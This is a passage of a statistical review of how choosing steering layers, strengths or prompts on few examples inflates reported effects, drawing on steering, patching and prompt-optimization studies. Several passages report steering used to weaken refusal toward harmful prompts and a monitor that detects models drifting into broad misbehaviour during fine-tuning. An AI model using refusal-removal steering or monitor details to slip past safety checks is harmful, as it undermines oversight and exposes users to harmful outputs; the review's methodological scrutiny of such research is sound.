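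Five instructions provide very little information here, because most steered answers score zero. A language model gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero and at least 1 otherwise. Difference-in-means vectors averaged 0.24 on the held-out instructions, so at most 24 per cent of those answers scored above zero.

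If at most 24 per cent of answers succeed, all five instructions in a new selection half would score zero at least a quarter of the time, averaged over concepts ($0.76^5 \approx 0.25$). A factor that works as well as the chosen one can therefore easily score no better than one that never works. The standard error of a five-instruction average could be as large as 0.29, more than the average score itself.

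The factors' true effects differ, so choosing one is easier than this suggests. Wu and colleagues found that as the factor increased, the model followed instructions steadily less well and, in the earlier layers, the concept score rose and then fell. Some factors are therefore clearly too weak or too strong, and noise matters most when choosing among the few in between.

Choosing a poor factor lowers the published scores only for methods that have a factor to choose, and none of this inflates any scores. Prompting, which has no factor, averaged 0.89. A poor choice is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 0.89 and 0.24, but it could matter where scores are close. At layer 10 of the smaller model, a trained steering method called ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 and prompting scored 0.698. A better factor might have closed some of that 0.065 gap.

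Each method's score at a given layer is averaged over 500 concepts and about 2,500 held-out answers, so it is a precise estimate of how well the method works when its factor is chosen using five instructions. We can't tell from those answers how well the method would work with the best factor.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, call this kind of factor selection brittle because steering vectors are sensitive to the factor. They also object that it takes hundreds of sampled responses per vector. *AxBench* used 140 responses for each concept and method, 70 of them to select among 14 factors, so each factor got only five. Bao and colleagues avoid the choice by training the factor together with the vector. They still have to tune learning rates and starting values, but only once per layer, not once per vector.

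*SteeringSafety* uses more validation data. Siu and colleagues used 40 per cent of each steered dataset to build vectors, 10 per cent to choose the configuration and 50 per cent to measure the result, so the test score is much less noisy than the score used to make the choice.

They also publish the winning configurations' validation scores, which show that the same procedure can be decisive in one case and close to arbitrary in another. To weaken refusal, they chose the configuration that made the model comply with the most harmful prompts, out of about 170. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the two methods that remove a direction reached compliance rates of 0.78 and 0.61. The three additive methods reached 0.01, 0.04 and 0.02, or roughly two, six and four prompts. With scores this low, a difference of one or two prompts can change which layer and strength are chosen.

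The winning strengths for contrastive activation addition on refusal also had opposite signs: −3 on Gemma-2-2B and 3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Steering therefore pushed activations against the vector in one model and along it in the other, even though Siu and colleagues built both vectors the same way. The models may really differ, but chance is an equally plausible explanation because the winning compliance rates were only 0.02 and 0.04. Siu and colleagues also found little agreement between methods on which layers or strengths were best.

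Low scores like these don't necessarily mean that noise led to a bad choice. When Siu and colleagues dropped the KL filter, the validation scores of two additive methods on Llama rose from 0.07 to 0.52 and from 0.01 to 0.58. The filter had excluded the configurations that worked, so they wouldn't have been selected even with more validation examples.

Scores can also be close when no method is near zero. For hallucinations about facts outside the prompt, the five winners on Qwen-2.5-7B scored between 0.130 and 0.145, or 26 to 29 questions out of 200. Their layers ranged from 13 to 21. The standard error of each score is about 0.025, which is larger than the spread between methods. Anyone using these validation scores to pick the best method would be choosing largely by chance.

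### Choosing and reporting on the same examples

Bajwa and Poesio ran their sweep on training transcripts and acknowledge that this causes a mild bias. If they also computed the steering vectors from those transcripts, the bias would come both from choosing the site on them and from fitting the vectors to them.

In Panickssery and colleagues' study, the upper reference across the smaller model's 32 layers is about 0.15 for a single behaviour with accuracy near 0.5. It falls to about 0.06 if we treat the layer they used for all seven behaviours as one choice based on 350 questions. Pooling the questions helps only because the behaviours favoured similar layers. If their best layers had differed, a shared layer would have been a compromise.

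*Trait-space Monitoring* pools in a similar way. It builds vectors for seven traits, such as honesty and power-seeking, then looks for one layer per model that suits all of them. At each candidate layer, it steers the model on 20 prompts per trait that were not used to build the vectors. A language model, without knowing which answer is which, compares answers steered towards the trait with unsteered ones, and unsteered ones with answers steered away from it. Each comparison scores 1 if the result is as expected, 0.5 if it is a tie, and 0 if the result is reversed or an answer is incoherent.

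The study tried four steering strengths and kept the largest one at which at least 90 per cent of answers stayed coherent at every candidate layer. This rule doesn't use the steering score, so a strength that scored well by chance had no advantage.

With 20 prompts per trait, there are 140 combinations of prompt and trait per layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, layer 14 scored 0.689 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.646 to 0.729), and the next best layer scored 0.648. The standard error implied by that interval is about 0.02. With only one trait's 20 prompts, the standard error would be about 0.06, and a lead of 0.04 would be very weak evidence that layer 14 was better.

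Pooling didn't produce a clear winner in every case. For Mistral 7B, layer 14 scored 0.521 and layer 20 scored 0.520. Layer 14's interval, 0.473 to 0.568, includes 0.5, the score expected if steering had no effect and all the answers were coherent. The intervals also account only for the choice of prompts. They treat each layer as fixed in advance, even though the layer usually won on those same prompts.

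The study's main result, however, is a detector rather than the steering scores. The detector reads activations at the chosen layer during fine-tuning to identify when training on narrow harmful data is making a model misbehave more widely. It missed 1.8 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0 per cent of safe ones. These figures come from 468 checkpoints trained on other datasets, so luck on the steering prompts can't have inflated them.

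The study also tested whether the detector would have worked better at another layer, which few steering papers do. It rebuilt the detector at four candidate layers in each of the four models and tested every version on the held-out checkpoints. The chosen layer separated dangerous from safe checkpoints best in every model. If the layers were equivalent and the models' results independent, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 256. In Llama and Gemma, the four layers performed almost equally well, but in Mistral and Qwen, some of the alternatives were clearly worse.

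McKenzie and colleagues steered models towards topics unrelated to the question they had been asked. Occasionally a model stopped partway through, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. They call this endogenous steering resistance and measure how often a model restarts in this way and improves its answer. They chose a layer because it showed this resistance most often.

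McKenzie and colleagues wanted to steer different models at similar relative depths, around 60 per cent of the way through. For Gemma-2-27B, suitable sparse autoencoders existed only at layers 10, 22 and 34, none of which matched that depth. They therefore ran all the experiments at both layer 22 and layer 34, then kept layer 22 because resistance was more frequent there. They state this criterion and explain that it gives each model the most favourable conditions in the comparison.

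Choosing a layer by its measured effect inflates that effect in principle, but very little in this case. The resistance rate in Gemma-2-27B was below 1 per cent over 4,914 responses, which gives a standard error of at most 0.14 percentage points. If two layers were equally good, the higher of their measured rates would overstate the true rate by about 0.08 points on average. The bias also works against the study's main finding, that Llama-3.3-70B shows far more explicit resistance (3.8 per cent) than the other models, because raising Gemma's rate makes the difference smaller.

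The choice of layer for Llama-3.3-70B matters more because it could favour the main finding. The model's sparse autoencoder came from layer 50, but McKenzie and colleagues steered at layer 33 because the results there were of higher quality. If they had tried all 80 layers with 4,877 responses each, and every layer had the same true rate, the best layer's measured rate would be about 0.7 points too high. Llama-3.3-70B leads every other model by at least 2.8 points, so this kind of selection could not account for its lead.

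This calculation treats the responses as independent, but they all come from the same 38 prompts. A layer that happened to suit those prompts could look better than it is, and collecting more responses to them would not fix this. New prompts are a better test, and McKenzie and colleagues had a second set of 20 from five other subject areas. They used it to check whether switching off 26 features found with the original prompts would still reduce resistance, not to test the choice of layer. But with steering at the chosen layer, Llama-3.3-70B showed resistance in 5.0 per cent of responses to the new prompts, which is at least as high as the rate on the original 38. That would be unexpected if the layer had scored best on the original prompts mainly by luck.

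## Interpretability experiments that re-test the chosen site on unused examples

Measuring shrinkage directly requires comparing a chosen configuration's effect on the examples used to choose it with its effect on unused examples. Studies that hold out data often report only the effect on unused examples. Five recent studies chose a site on some examples and tested it on others, and three of them report enough to compare the two effects. In the largest comparison, the average effect fell by less than 1 per cent, and in another the drops were 6 to 9 per cent. The only large drop occurred in a model with 14 examples, and selection is only one possible explanation for it.

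### Steering with 68 to 300 validation questions

Raj (2026) made the largest comparison in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applying contrastive activation addition to seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the behaviour, Raj built the vectors from 204 to 900 questions, chose the configuration on a validation set of another 68 to 300, and kept a test set of about the same size. Each question has two possible answers, and the effect is the change in the average probability that the model gives to the answer matching the behaviour.

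Raj searched for a layer in two stages. Raj first added each vector at every layer with strengths of 1 and −1, and found the layer where the two results differed most. Raj then tried eight nonzero strengths between −2 and 2 at that layer and the four on either side, and kept the layer with the largest combined gain from steering towards the behaviour and away from it. For a 32-layer model, this means testing 118 different combinations of layer and strength.

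With the layer fixed, Raj chose the strength for each steering direction by finding the largest validation gain that didn't lower accuracy on three general benchmarks by more than a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Across all models, behaviours, directions and limits, this produced 109 different interventions.

Their average gain was 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the test questions. Individual gains changed by 0.019 on average, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. Raj also reports a rank correlation of 0.945 between validation and test gains. This is weak evidence about whether the validation gains were inflated, because the correlation would be just as high if every gain had fallen by the same amount.

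Raj gives no confidence interval for the drop of 0.001, but we can estimate its uncertainty roughly from the typical change of 0.019. If the 28 combinations of model and behaviour were independent, the drop would have a standard error of about 0.005. The results would then be compatible with an inflation of 0.01, or 8 per cent of the gain, but not with one of 0.03.

The same changes imply a standard error of about 0.017 for a single measured gain. For 118 equally good and independent configurations, the normal model predicts an inflation of about 0.04. The actual drop was much smaller, probably for several reasons.

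Raj tested all the configurations for a behaviour on the same questions, so their errors were probably correlated. The layers also differed a lot in quality. In Mistral, six of the seven behaviours did best at layer 13, and in Qwen2.5, five of the seven did best at layer 18. Each behaviour had its own validation questions, so this much agreement is unlikely to be luck alone.

The accuracy limit probably reduced inflation too. Where it ruled out the strongest settings, the final strength depended partly on benchmark questions unrelated to the behaviour, and the reported intervention was not the one with the highest validation gain.

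The averages combine behaviours with different amounts of data. Corrigibility (whether a model accepts correction or shutdown) had 68 validation questions, while sycophancy and hallucination had 300 each. A larger drop for corrigibility might not show in the overall average. The result is good evidence that a few hundred questions are enough to prevent much inflation in this kind of sweep, but weaker evidence that 68 are enough.

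### A limit on side effects that interventions passed by luck

Raj's benchmark results held up much less well on new questions. Raj chose a strength using between 1,418 and 1,500 questions from each of three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag). A strength was acceptable only if the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the limit on all three, so every chosen intervention passed on those questions.

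Raj then repeated the check on new questions from the same benchmarks, and also required a clearly positive behavioural gain on the test set:

| Largest permitted loss of accuracy | Nonzero interventions chosen | Still met both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 interventions still had a clear behavioural gain. Nearly all the failures therefore came from the benchmarks.

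This is selection by a threshold, much like reporting a single candidate only when its measured effect is positive. Suppose an intervention changes whether the model is right on 5 per cent of questions and, on average, corrects as many answers as it makes wrong. With 1,500 questions, the confidence interval would extend about one point below the measured change, so the intervention would pass the 1-point limit on a given benchmark only about half the time. It would have to pass on all three. Many interventions that passed the first check would have done so partly by chance, and they would need similar luck to pass on the new questions.

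In the same example, a 3-point limit would hardly ever reject a harmless intervention, which fits the much higher survival rate at that limit. Failures at 3 points are therefore more likely to reflect real accuracy losses. Raj likewise notes that low survival at 1 point may partly reflect the wide confidence bounds. The new ARC-Challenge set was also smaller, with 1,172 questions instead of 1,418, which made the second check slightly harder to pass even without selection.

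### Choosing again on five random splits

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compares sources of activations for building a steering vector. One source is the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour, before the model has answered. Another is the average over a finished answer that shows the behaviour. A third, called hybrid, combines an instruction, three examples and the beginning of an answer that stops just before the behaviour would appear.

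Ye and colleagues tested these sources on 20 target behaviours in three models, with 70 to 100 questions per behaviour. For most ways of building a vector, they read activations at four depths, added the vector at four depths, and tried a range of strengths. They kept the configuration with the highest success rate, meaning the share of answers that showed the behaviour and were still readable. For the main results, they used the same questions to choose the configuration and to report its score, and they acknowledge that the absolute scores may be too high.

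They then checked the main comparisons on five random splits of the questions. For each split, they chose both layers and the strength on the validation part and measured success on the rest. They report how much the two prompt-based sources outperformed the finished answers.

The same gains can be calculated from the main results by subtracting one success rate from another. Both sets of results use the same measure and the same way of averaging over behaviours, so the gains can be compared:

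| Model | Source | Gain on the questions used to choose | Gain on held-out questions (uncertainty interval) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt | 0.217 | 0.198 (0.147 to 0.249) | 0.019 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hybrid | 0.270 | 0.253 (0.192 to 0.315) | 0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompt | 0.313 | 0.287 (0.219 to 0.354) | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hybrid | 0.447 | 0.414 (0.325 to 0.492) | 0.033 |
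| Gemma-2-9B | Prompt | 0.305 | 0.281 (0.208 to 0.348) | 0.024 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Hybrid | 0.344 | 0.320 (0.251 to 0.388) | 0.024 |

All six gains fell by 6 to 9 per cent. The two gains for each model share a baseline and use the same questions, so the six results aren't independent. But the drops are similar in all three models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Every original gain lies inside the corresponding held-out interval, but the drops could still be more than noise. The intervals allow for variation across behaviours and questions, and most of that variation affects the original and held-out gains in the same way because they come from the same pool of questions. An interval for the drop itself would probably be much narrower, but Ye and colleagues don't calculate one.

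Random splitting also rules out some other causes. The validation and test questions are of the same kind, and the 16 prompts used to build each vector are separate from both. For a fixed configuration, the average score over many random splits would be almost the same as the score on all the questions. With only five splits, the test questions could still have been slightly harder by chance.

However, the drop reflects more than inflation. Each split leaves fewer questions for choosing the configuration than the main search had, so some extra regret also lowers the held-out gain. The search may also have differed slightly. Ye and colleagues say they chose separately for each behaviour in the split analysis, but don't mention this when describing the main search.

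Choosing the best configuration may have inflated the success rates more than the gains over the baseline. Ye and colleagues also tuned the baseline, so its success rate was probably too high too. If tuning raised the prompt source's rate by 0.05 and the baseline's by 0.03, the gain would be only 0.02 too high. The inflation was probably larger for the prompt-based sources, since their success rates were closer to 0.5, where results vary most from question to question.

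When a study compares two equally tuned methods, the measured difference can be fairly accurate even if both scores are too high, because the errors can largely cancel. They don't cancel when a study compares a tuned intervention with an unsteered model, since tuning inflates only the intervention's score.

### Patching with 14 and 32 items

Only one of the three comparisons includes a model with fewer than 20 examples available for choosing the site. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) studied prompts that give a familiar word a new meaning. For example, a prompt might say that "small" means "big" in a certain game, then ask for a synonym of "small". The right answer is now "big", but the word's usual meaning still makes "tiny" more likely than it should be. A neutral version of the prompt gives the meaning "big" to a word with few associations, such as "thing".

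Wang copied activations from the neutral run into the run with the familiar word at three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning in the definition, and the same word in the later question. Wang measured how much of the right answer's lost advantage each patch recovered, as a normalized score, and compared patching all three positions with patching the best two.

Each model had three possible patching points per layer: the input, the middle and the output. That makes 84 sites in a 28-layer model like Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 57 are distinct because each layer's output is the next layer's input.

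Wang first used all the items to find the site where the three-position patch worked best. At that site, patching three positions restored more than patching the best two in all five models. Wang then divided the items at random 200 times per model, chose on one part (the discovery items) and measured the advantage of three positions over two on the other part:

| Model | Items | Advantage on all items | Average held-out advantage (95% interval over splits) | Splits with a positive advantage |
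|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32 | 0.11 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.34) | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-IT | 32 | 0.33 | 0.31 (−0.01 to 0.56) | 95% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32 | 0.35 | 0.39 (0.03 to 0.66) | 97.5% |
| OLMo-1B | 32 | 0.19 | 0.18 (0.08 to 0.28) | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 14 | 0.36 | 0.19 (−0.11 to 0.58) | 82.5% |

"IT" marks models trained to follow instructions. In the four models with 32 items, the average advantage was about 0.25 both on all items and on held-out items. In the model with 14 items, the advantage fell by almost half on held-out items.

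That is the pattern we would expect if a small selection set caused the shrinkage. The random splits also rule out harder held-out items as the only explanation. If every split had chosen the same site and the same pair of positions, the average over the 200 splits would have been close to 0.36, because each item would have been held out about equally often. The average was 0.19, so either many splits chose a different site or pair, or the two figures come from different selection rules.

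Wang may have used different rules to choose the site for the full set of items and for the splits. To measure the three-position patch's advantage over pairs on all items, Wang chose the site where the three-position patch worked best and compared the pairs at that same site. For the splits, Wang describes choosing the best site, layer and combination of positions on the discovery items. If the best pair could use its own site there, it would be a stronger competitor to the three-position patch.

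The neutral and familiar-word prompts differ only at the defined word and the question word. Patching both words near the input therefore almost replaces one prompt with the other, which can restore much of the lost advantage by itself. So a change of rule could lower the held-out advantage even if there were no noise in the selection. But the advantage barely changed in the other four models under the same rules, so the rule change is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

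Wang also chose the layer by how much of the effect the three-position patch restored, but reported that patch's advantage over the best two-position patch. The three-position patch restored nearly the whole effect at the chosen layer in every model, but the layer's depth varied widely. It was layer 3 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 15 in its instruction-trained version, and layer 12 in Gemma-2-2B and 3 in its instruction-trained version. Patching all three positions may therefore restore nearly the whole effect at several layers, while patching two restores different amounts at different layers. If so, a few items could easily change which layer is chosen, and with it the reported advantage.

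A single model with few items would be weak evidence that the number of items caused the drop, even if there were no problem with the rules. Gemma-2-2B-IT had only 14 usable items partly because the familiar meaning interfered less often than in the other models, and it may differ from them in other ways that matter for patching.

The variation between splits isn't clear evidence that sample size explains the drop either. If individual items varied equally in both models, the interval for Gemma-2-2B-IT, which had 14 items, should be about one and a half times as wide as the interval for Gemma-2-2B, which had 32 items and no drop. The actual widths are 0.69 and 0.63.

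The interval of −0.11 to 0.58 includes the original 0.36, but it describes how much the result varied between splits of the same 14 items, not how much it would vary on new ones. More splits would make the average of 0.19 more precise for these items, but couldn't show whether the items are typical.

Wang doesn't report how many items each split used for selection or the advantage on those items. The usual measure of shrinkage would compare that advantage with the held-out advantage in each split. The drop from 0.36 to 0.19 instead compares a choice made on all 14 items with choices made on fewer, so it includes some extra regret, as in Ye and colleagues' study.

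One could test the effect of sample size by drawing 14 of the 32 items at random in each of the other models and repeating the whole procedure with one selection rule. If the advantage fell in those models too, sample size would be a much more convincing explanation. Wang has released the code and the patching results, so this test would not need new prompts.

### Held-out effects without a validation effect to compare

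*Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) reports a larger search than any of the three studies above, but gives only the test effects as numbers. The method builds steering vectors automatically from the questions that a model gets right and wrong. Cui and Chen split each dataset 3:1:1 into training, validation and test sets, with up to 2,400 training questions. They tried 18 layers and about 14 strengths, or roughly 250 configurations, and repeated the experiment 15 times for each task and model.

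The test gains were sometimes large. For sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose by 0.33 to 0.43, depending on the variant of the method.

Cui and Chen plot validation accuracy by layer, taking the best result over all strengths, and by strength, taking the best result over all layers. Each point is therefore the best result of a smaller search and probably somewhat too high. Comparing the peak with the printed test accuracy would show the shrinkage, but a drop of one or two percentage points is too small to read reliably off a plot.

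Some test results suggest that shrinkage occurred. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, steering had almost no effect on two of the three models, with average changes between −0.01 and 0.00. But the best of the 250 configurations, which included very weak ones, almost certainly scored at least as high on validation as the unsteered model, and probably higher. Any gain the chosen configuration had on validation must have mostly disappeared on the test questions.

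In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied models that propose an answer and then often start checking it again with a word such as "Wait". They built one vector from a model's stated confidence and another from the difference between a final proposal and earlier ones. They used 40 per cent of the proposals to build the vectors, 20 per cent to choose the steering strength and the site, from two possible sites per layer, and 40 per cent for testing.

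The main comparison plots the validation sweeps as curves and gives the effects on 500 test proposals as numbers. Each effect is the difference in the probability of a backtracking word between steering in one direction and steering in the opposite direction. In the three models, the effects were 0.585, 0.645 and 0.744 for the confidence vector, and 0.556, 0.641 and 0.814 for the other vector.

Cheng and colleagues measured these effects on data they hadn't used to choose the site, but they did make a small selection on the test data. They built each kind of vector separately from five datasets, tested all five versions, and reported the results of the best one for each model.

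With 500 proposals, the resulting inflation is probably no more than about 0.03, and likely well below that, because the five confidence vectors were very similar and Cheng and colleagues tested them on the same proposals. It could still matter for comparing the two kinds of vector, because the confidence vector leads by only 0.029 and 0.004 in two of the models. Much of the inflation should cancel out, since both kinds were represented by the best of five versions, but a lead of 0.004 would be weak evidence even without inflation. Cheng and colleagues describe the two kinds as comparable. They could have avoided the problem by choosing the dataset on the validation proposals as well.

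### Larger changes from new topics and a new judge

Some changes in these studies are much larger than the measured drops and were not caused by choosing a site that happened to work well on a few examples. Raj built separate sycophancy vectors from questions about natural-language processing and questions about politics, then tested each vector on both topics at the same layer and strength. In the nine cases with a clear gain on the original topic, the median gain on the other topic was 46.5 per cent as large.

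In Llama 3.1, the vector built from language-processing questions reduced sycophancy by 0.264 on that topic and by 0.070 on politics. A change of topic can also increase the effect. The vector built from political questions reduced the same model's sycophancy by 0.032 on politics and by 0.085 on language processing. Selection can't explain either change, because the configuration was the same for both topics.

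The choice of judge can matter just as much. Ye and colleagues used a Qwen model to decide which answers were successful, then had a Gemma model rescore them. The hybrid source's gain in Qwen2.5-7B was 0.447 with the Qwen judge and 0.286 with the Gemma judge. That difference is about five times the 0.033 drop on held-out questions. If they had changed judges between validation and testing, most of the apparent shrinkage would have come from the new judge.

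## Experiments outside interpretability that measure the same inflation

The steering studies didn't deliberately vary the number of validation examples, so they can't show how inflation changes with that number. Hu and Tang did vary it, in experiments on language models that rewrite their own instructions. The candidates are pieces of text instead of layers, but they are chosen in much the same way, by scoring several on a small set of examples and keeping the best one.

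### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The three tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer expected (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by intent (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K).

In each round, the model receives its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then writes four new instructions. The best of the four replaces the current instruction if it scores higher on the selection set, which stays the same for all 20 rounds. Another 600 items per task are never used to choose an instruction, only to measure how good it really is.

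In some runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on all 600 held-out items. They then drew a small random selection set from the 600, picked each round's best candidate on it, and used the remaining items to measure that candidate's lead over the round's average. With 16 selection items, this lead was only 1 to 51 per cent of the lead measured on the selection set, depending on the model and task.

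The normal model explains why this range is so wide. The surviving share is $s^2/(s^2+e_\eta^2)$, where $s$ is the spread of the candidates' true effects and $e_\eta$ is the part of the error specific to each candidate. The spread was 0.6 percentage points in one setting and about 7 in several others. If $e_\eta$ is 6.5 points at 16 items, which is plausible for these runs, the formula gives surviving shares of about 1 and 54 per cent. Across nine settings and several set sizes, the predicted share was off by 0.06 on average.

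### Selection sets of 16, 64 and 256 items

Hu and Tang then ran a larger study, with hypotheses written down in advance. They drew the example mistakes from a separate pool so that the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table shows averages over eight runs, in percentage points. The gap is the final instruction's selection score minus its held-out accuracy, and the gain is its held-out improvement over the starting instruction.

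| Model and task | Gap with 16 items | Gap with 64 | Gap with 256 | Gain with 16 items | Gain with 64 | Gain with 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

The gap was 13 to 20 points with 16 items and 1 to 5 points with 256, so using 16 times as many items reduced it by a factor of 4 to 13. Under the normal model, the expected factor for a single choice is 4 if the candidates are equally good and nearly 16 if their real differences are much larger than the noise. The observed factors fall in that range, but they are imprecise because the smallest gaps have standard errors of almost a point.

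On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points over the run while held-out accuracy fell slightly. Someone who looked only at the selection scores would have wrongly concluded that the run was making progress.

### Predictions that failed

Hu and Tang expected larger selection sets to produce better instructions as well as more accurate scores. That happened on TREC, where 256 items added 10.5 points to the held-out gain of the smaller model and 6.4 to that of the larger one. On GSM8K, the difference was 1.6 points, with a standard error of 2.2. On Banking77, the gap shrank by an estimated 10.5 points, as predicted, but the reduction fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058).

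In a smaller exploratory study, they had also seen 16-item loops lower Banking77 accuracy by an average of 5.4 points over three runs. In the new study, the average loss was 0.6 points, and only four of the eight runs lost accuracy.

Two stricter rules for accepting a new instruction did no better than the simple rule of keeping whichever instruction scored higher. One of them, select-then-confirm, chooses the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half. With 16 items, it ended 1.6 points below the simple rule on average (standard error 1.2), and 6.4 points below it for the 7-billion-parameter model on TREC. The other rule accepts a candidate only if its true gain, as estimated from earlier runs, is positive. It ended 2.1 points below the simple rule (standard error 1.1).

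The accepted changes suggest why confirmation didn't help. Across the 16-item runs, select-then-confirm accepted 31 changes, 5 of which lowered held-out accuracy, while the simple rule accepted 69, 19 of which lowered it. Confirmation prevented most of the harmful changes, but with only eight items in each half, it also rejected many useful ones. The confirmation half also stopped being independent after the first round, because the loop reused it in every later round.

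The simple rule may also become stricter by itself, because once an instruction with a lucky score is in place, new candidates have trouble beating that inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. In one test, they drew a new selection set in every round, which removes the old instruction's lucky score. The loop then accepted twice as many changes but gained only 14.4 points of held-out accuracy instead of 21.3. This is weak evidence, since the test covered a single setting with three runs.

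The comparison between the rules came out differently when Hu and Tang looked at single decisions, each made with a fresh set of 16 items. The average decision under the simple rule lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while select-then-confirm raised it by 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. A layer sweep is usually a single decision, so this comparison is more relevant to it than the 20-round runs. The poor results in those runs are therefore weak evidence against confirming a chosen layer on new examples.

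After 19 rounds, Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. With 16 selection items, the loop's own estimate of its improvement was 10.8 points too high on average, with a root-mean-square error of 15.5 points. Scoring on the 64 new items removed the bias and reduced the error to 5.7 points. That is still almost as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points, so the check can show that a large reported gain is wrong but can't measure a small one.

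### Two programs that search for better prompts

Hu and Tang also tested two published prompt optimizers, in case the results were peculiar to their own loop. GEPA has a language model read a prompt's failures and propose revisions, builds up a pool of candidates, and returns the one with the best validation score. MIPROv2 has a language model propose a set of instructions at the start (16 in these experiments) and then searches among them.

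With 16 validation items, GEPA improved the validation score on TREC by 38.8 points and the held-out score by 19.2. On Banking77, the improvements were 18.8 and 1.2 points. With 256 validation items, the validation and held-out improvements differed by at most 3 points.

But the prompts that GEPA found with 256 items were no better. Scoring a candidate on 16 items takes fewer evaluations, so GEPA could try many more candidates within the same budget. In a longer run on TREC, it collected 91 candidates with 16 validation items, for a held-out gain of 18.5 points, and 9 candidates with 256 items, for a gain of 19.0. An experimenter choosing among a model's layers can't make up for a small validation set by trying many more candidates, because the model has a limited number of layers.

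MIPROv2 is more like a layer sweep because it chose among nearly the same candidates whichever validation set it used. On TREC, its validation gain was 11.2 points with 16 items and 12.1 with 256, but its held-out gains were 5.8 and 11.4. With 16 items, it chose a worse instruction (regret), and the validation score overstated that instruction's gain enough to hide the difference (inflation). Three of the ten runs with 16 items ended with the starting instruction because six to nine candidates tied for first place and MIPROv2 kept the first of them.

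The normal model also worked better for MIPROv2. Across the two tasks and two set sizes, it predicted overstatements of 9.0, 0.9, 7.7 and 1.9 points, and the observed values were 5.5, 0.7, 6.6 and 2.4. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. GEPA writes new prompts by revising ones that have already done well on the validation items, so its candidates have been through several rounds of selection before the final choice, while the formula allows for only one round.

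### When a validation gain turns into a loss

Giummarra and colleagues tested GEPA and a second program, SkillOpt, on two newer models. SkillOpt edits a page of advice that accompanies the prompt, and accepts an edit only if it raises the score on a selection set. In one run, Qwen3.8-27B answered questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Answers were scored by F1, which reflects how many words an answer shares with the correct one. SkillOpt accepted one edit out of 20, which raised F1 on the 100 selection questions from 0.620 to 0.776. On 500 held-out questions, however, F1 was lower with the edited page (0.789) than with the original prompt (0.822).

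Luck in choosing among 20 edits is unlikely to explain the 15.6-point gain, although it looks like a case of the winner's curse. For luck to typically produce a gain that large, about 70 per cent of the questions would have had to change from completely right to completely wrong or the reverse.

The starting scores also differ by too much for chance to explain, at 0.620 on one set of questions and 0.822 on the other, even though both sets came from the same shuffled pool. Perhaps SkillOpt ran the model differently during selection, and the edit fixed a problem that didn't arise in the final test. The edited page also came with a wrapper that the original prompt lacked. In an earlier run of the same experiment, SkillOpt produced a different page that lost only 0.3 points.

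The four runs with the other model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, are easier to interpret. Giummarra and colleagues ran the simulation of useless revisions described earlier for each run. The table compares the real and simulated gains, in points. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems.

| Program and task | Gain on selection questions | Median gain from luck alone | 95th percentile of luck | Gain on held-out questions |
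|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

One SkillOpt run and one GEPA run had the same selection gain of 6.0 points, but SkillOpt had compared 20 candidates on 50 questions, while GEPA had compared 3 on 100. Only GEPA's gain was larger than luck would usually produce, and most of it remained on held-out data. The size of a validation gain therefore means little without the number of candidates and examples used in the selection. Four runs are too few to show how well the simulation separates real gains from lucky ones in general.

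The loss of 6.2 points on HotpotQA is too large to be regression towards zero, so the accepted edit was probably harmful. The edit was an instruction to include qualifiers, as in "8,211 at the 2010 census" where "8,211" was enough, and the longer answers scored worse. Selecting on a noisy set can lead to accepting harmful changes as well as ineffective ones.

### The same checkpoint measured on two halves

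Researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during fine-tuning. Like layers, checkpoints have an order, and neighbouring ones tend to behave alike. Researchers usually keep only one, often the one with the best validation score. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured how much this choice inflates the score in 75 fine-tuning runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each.

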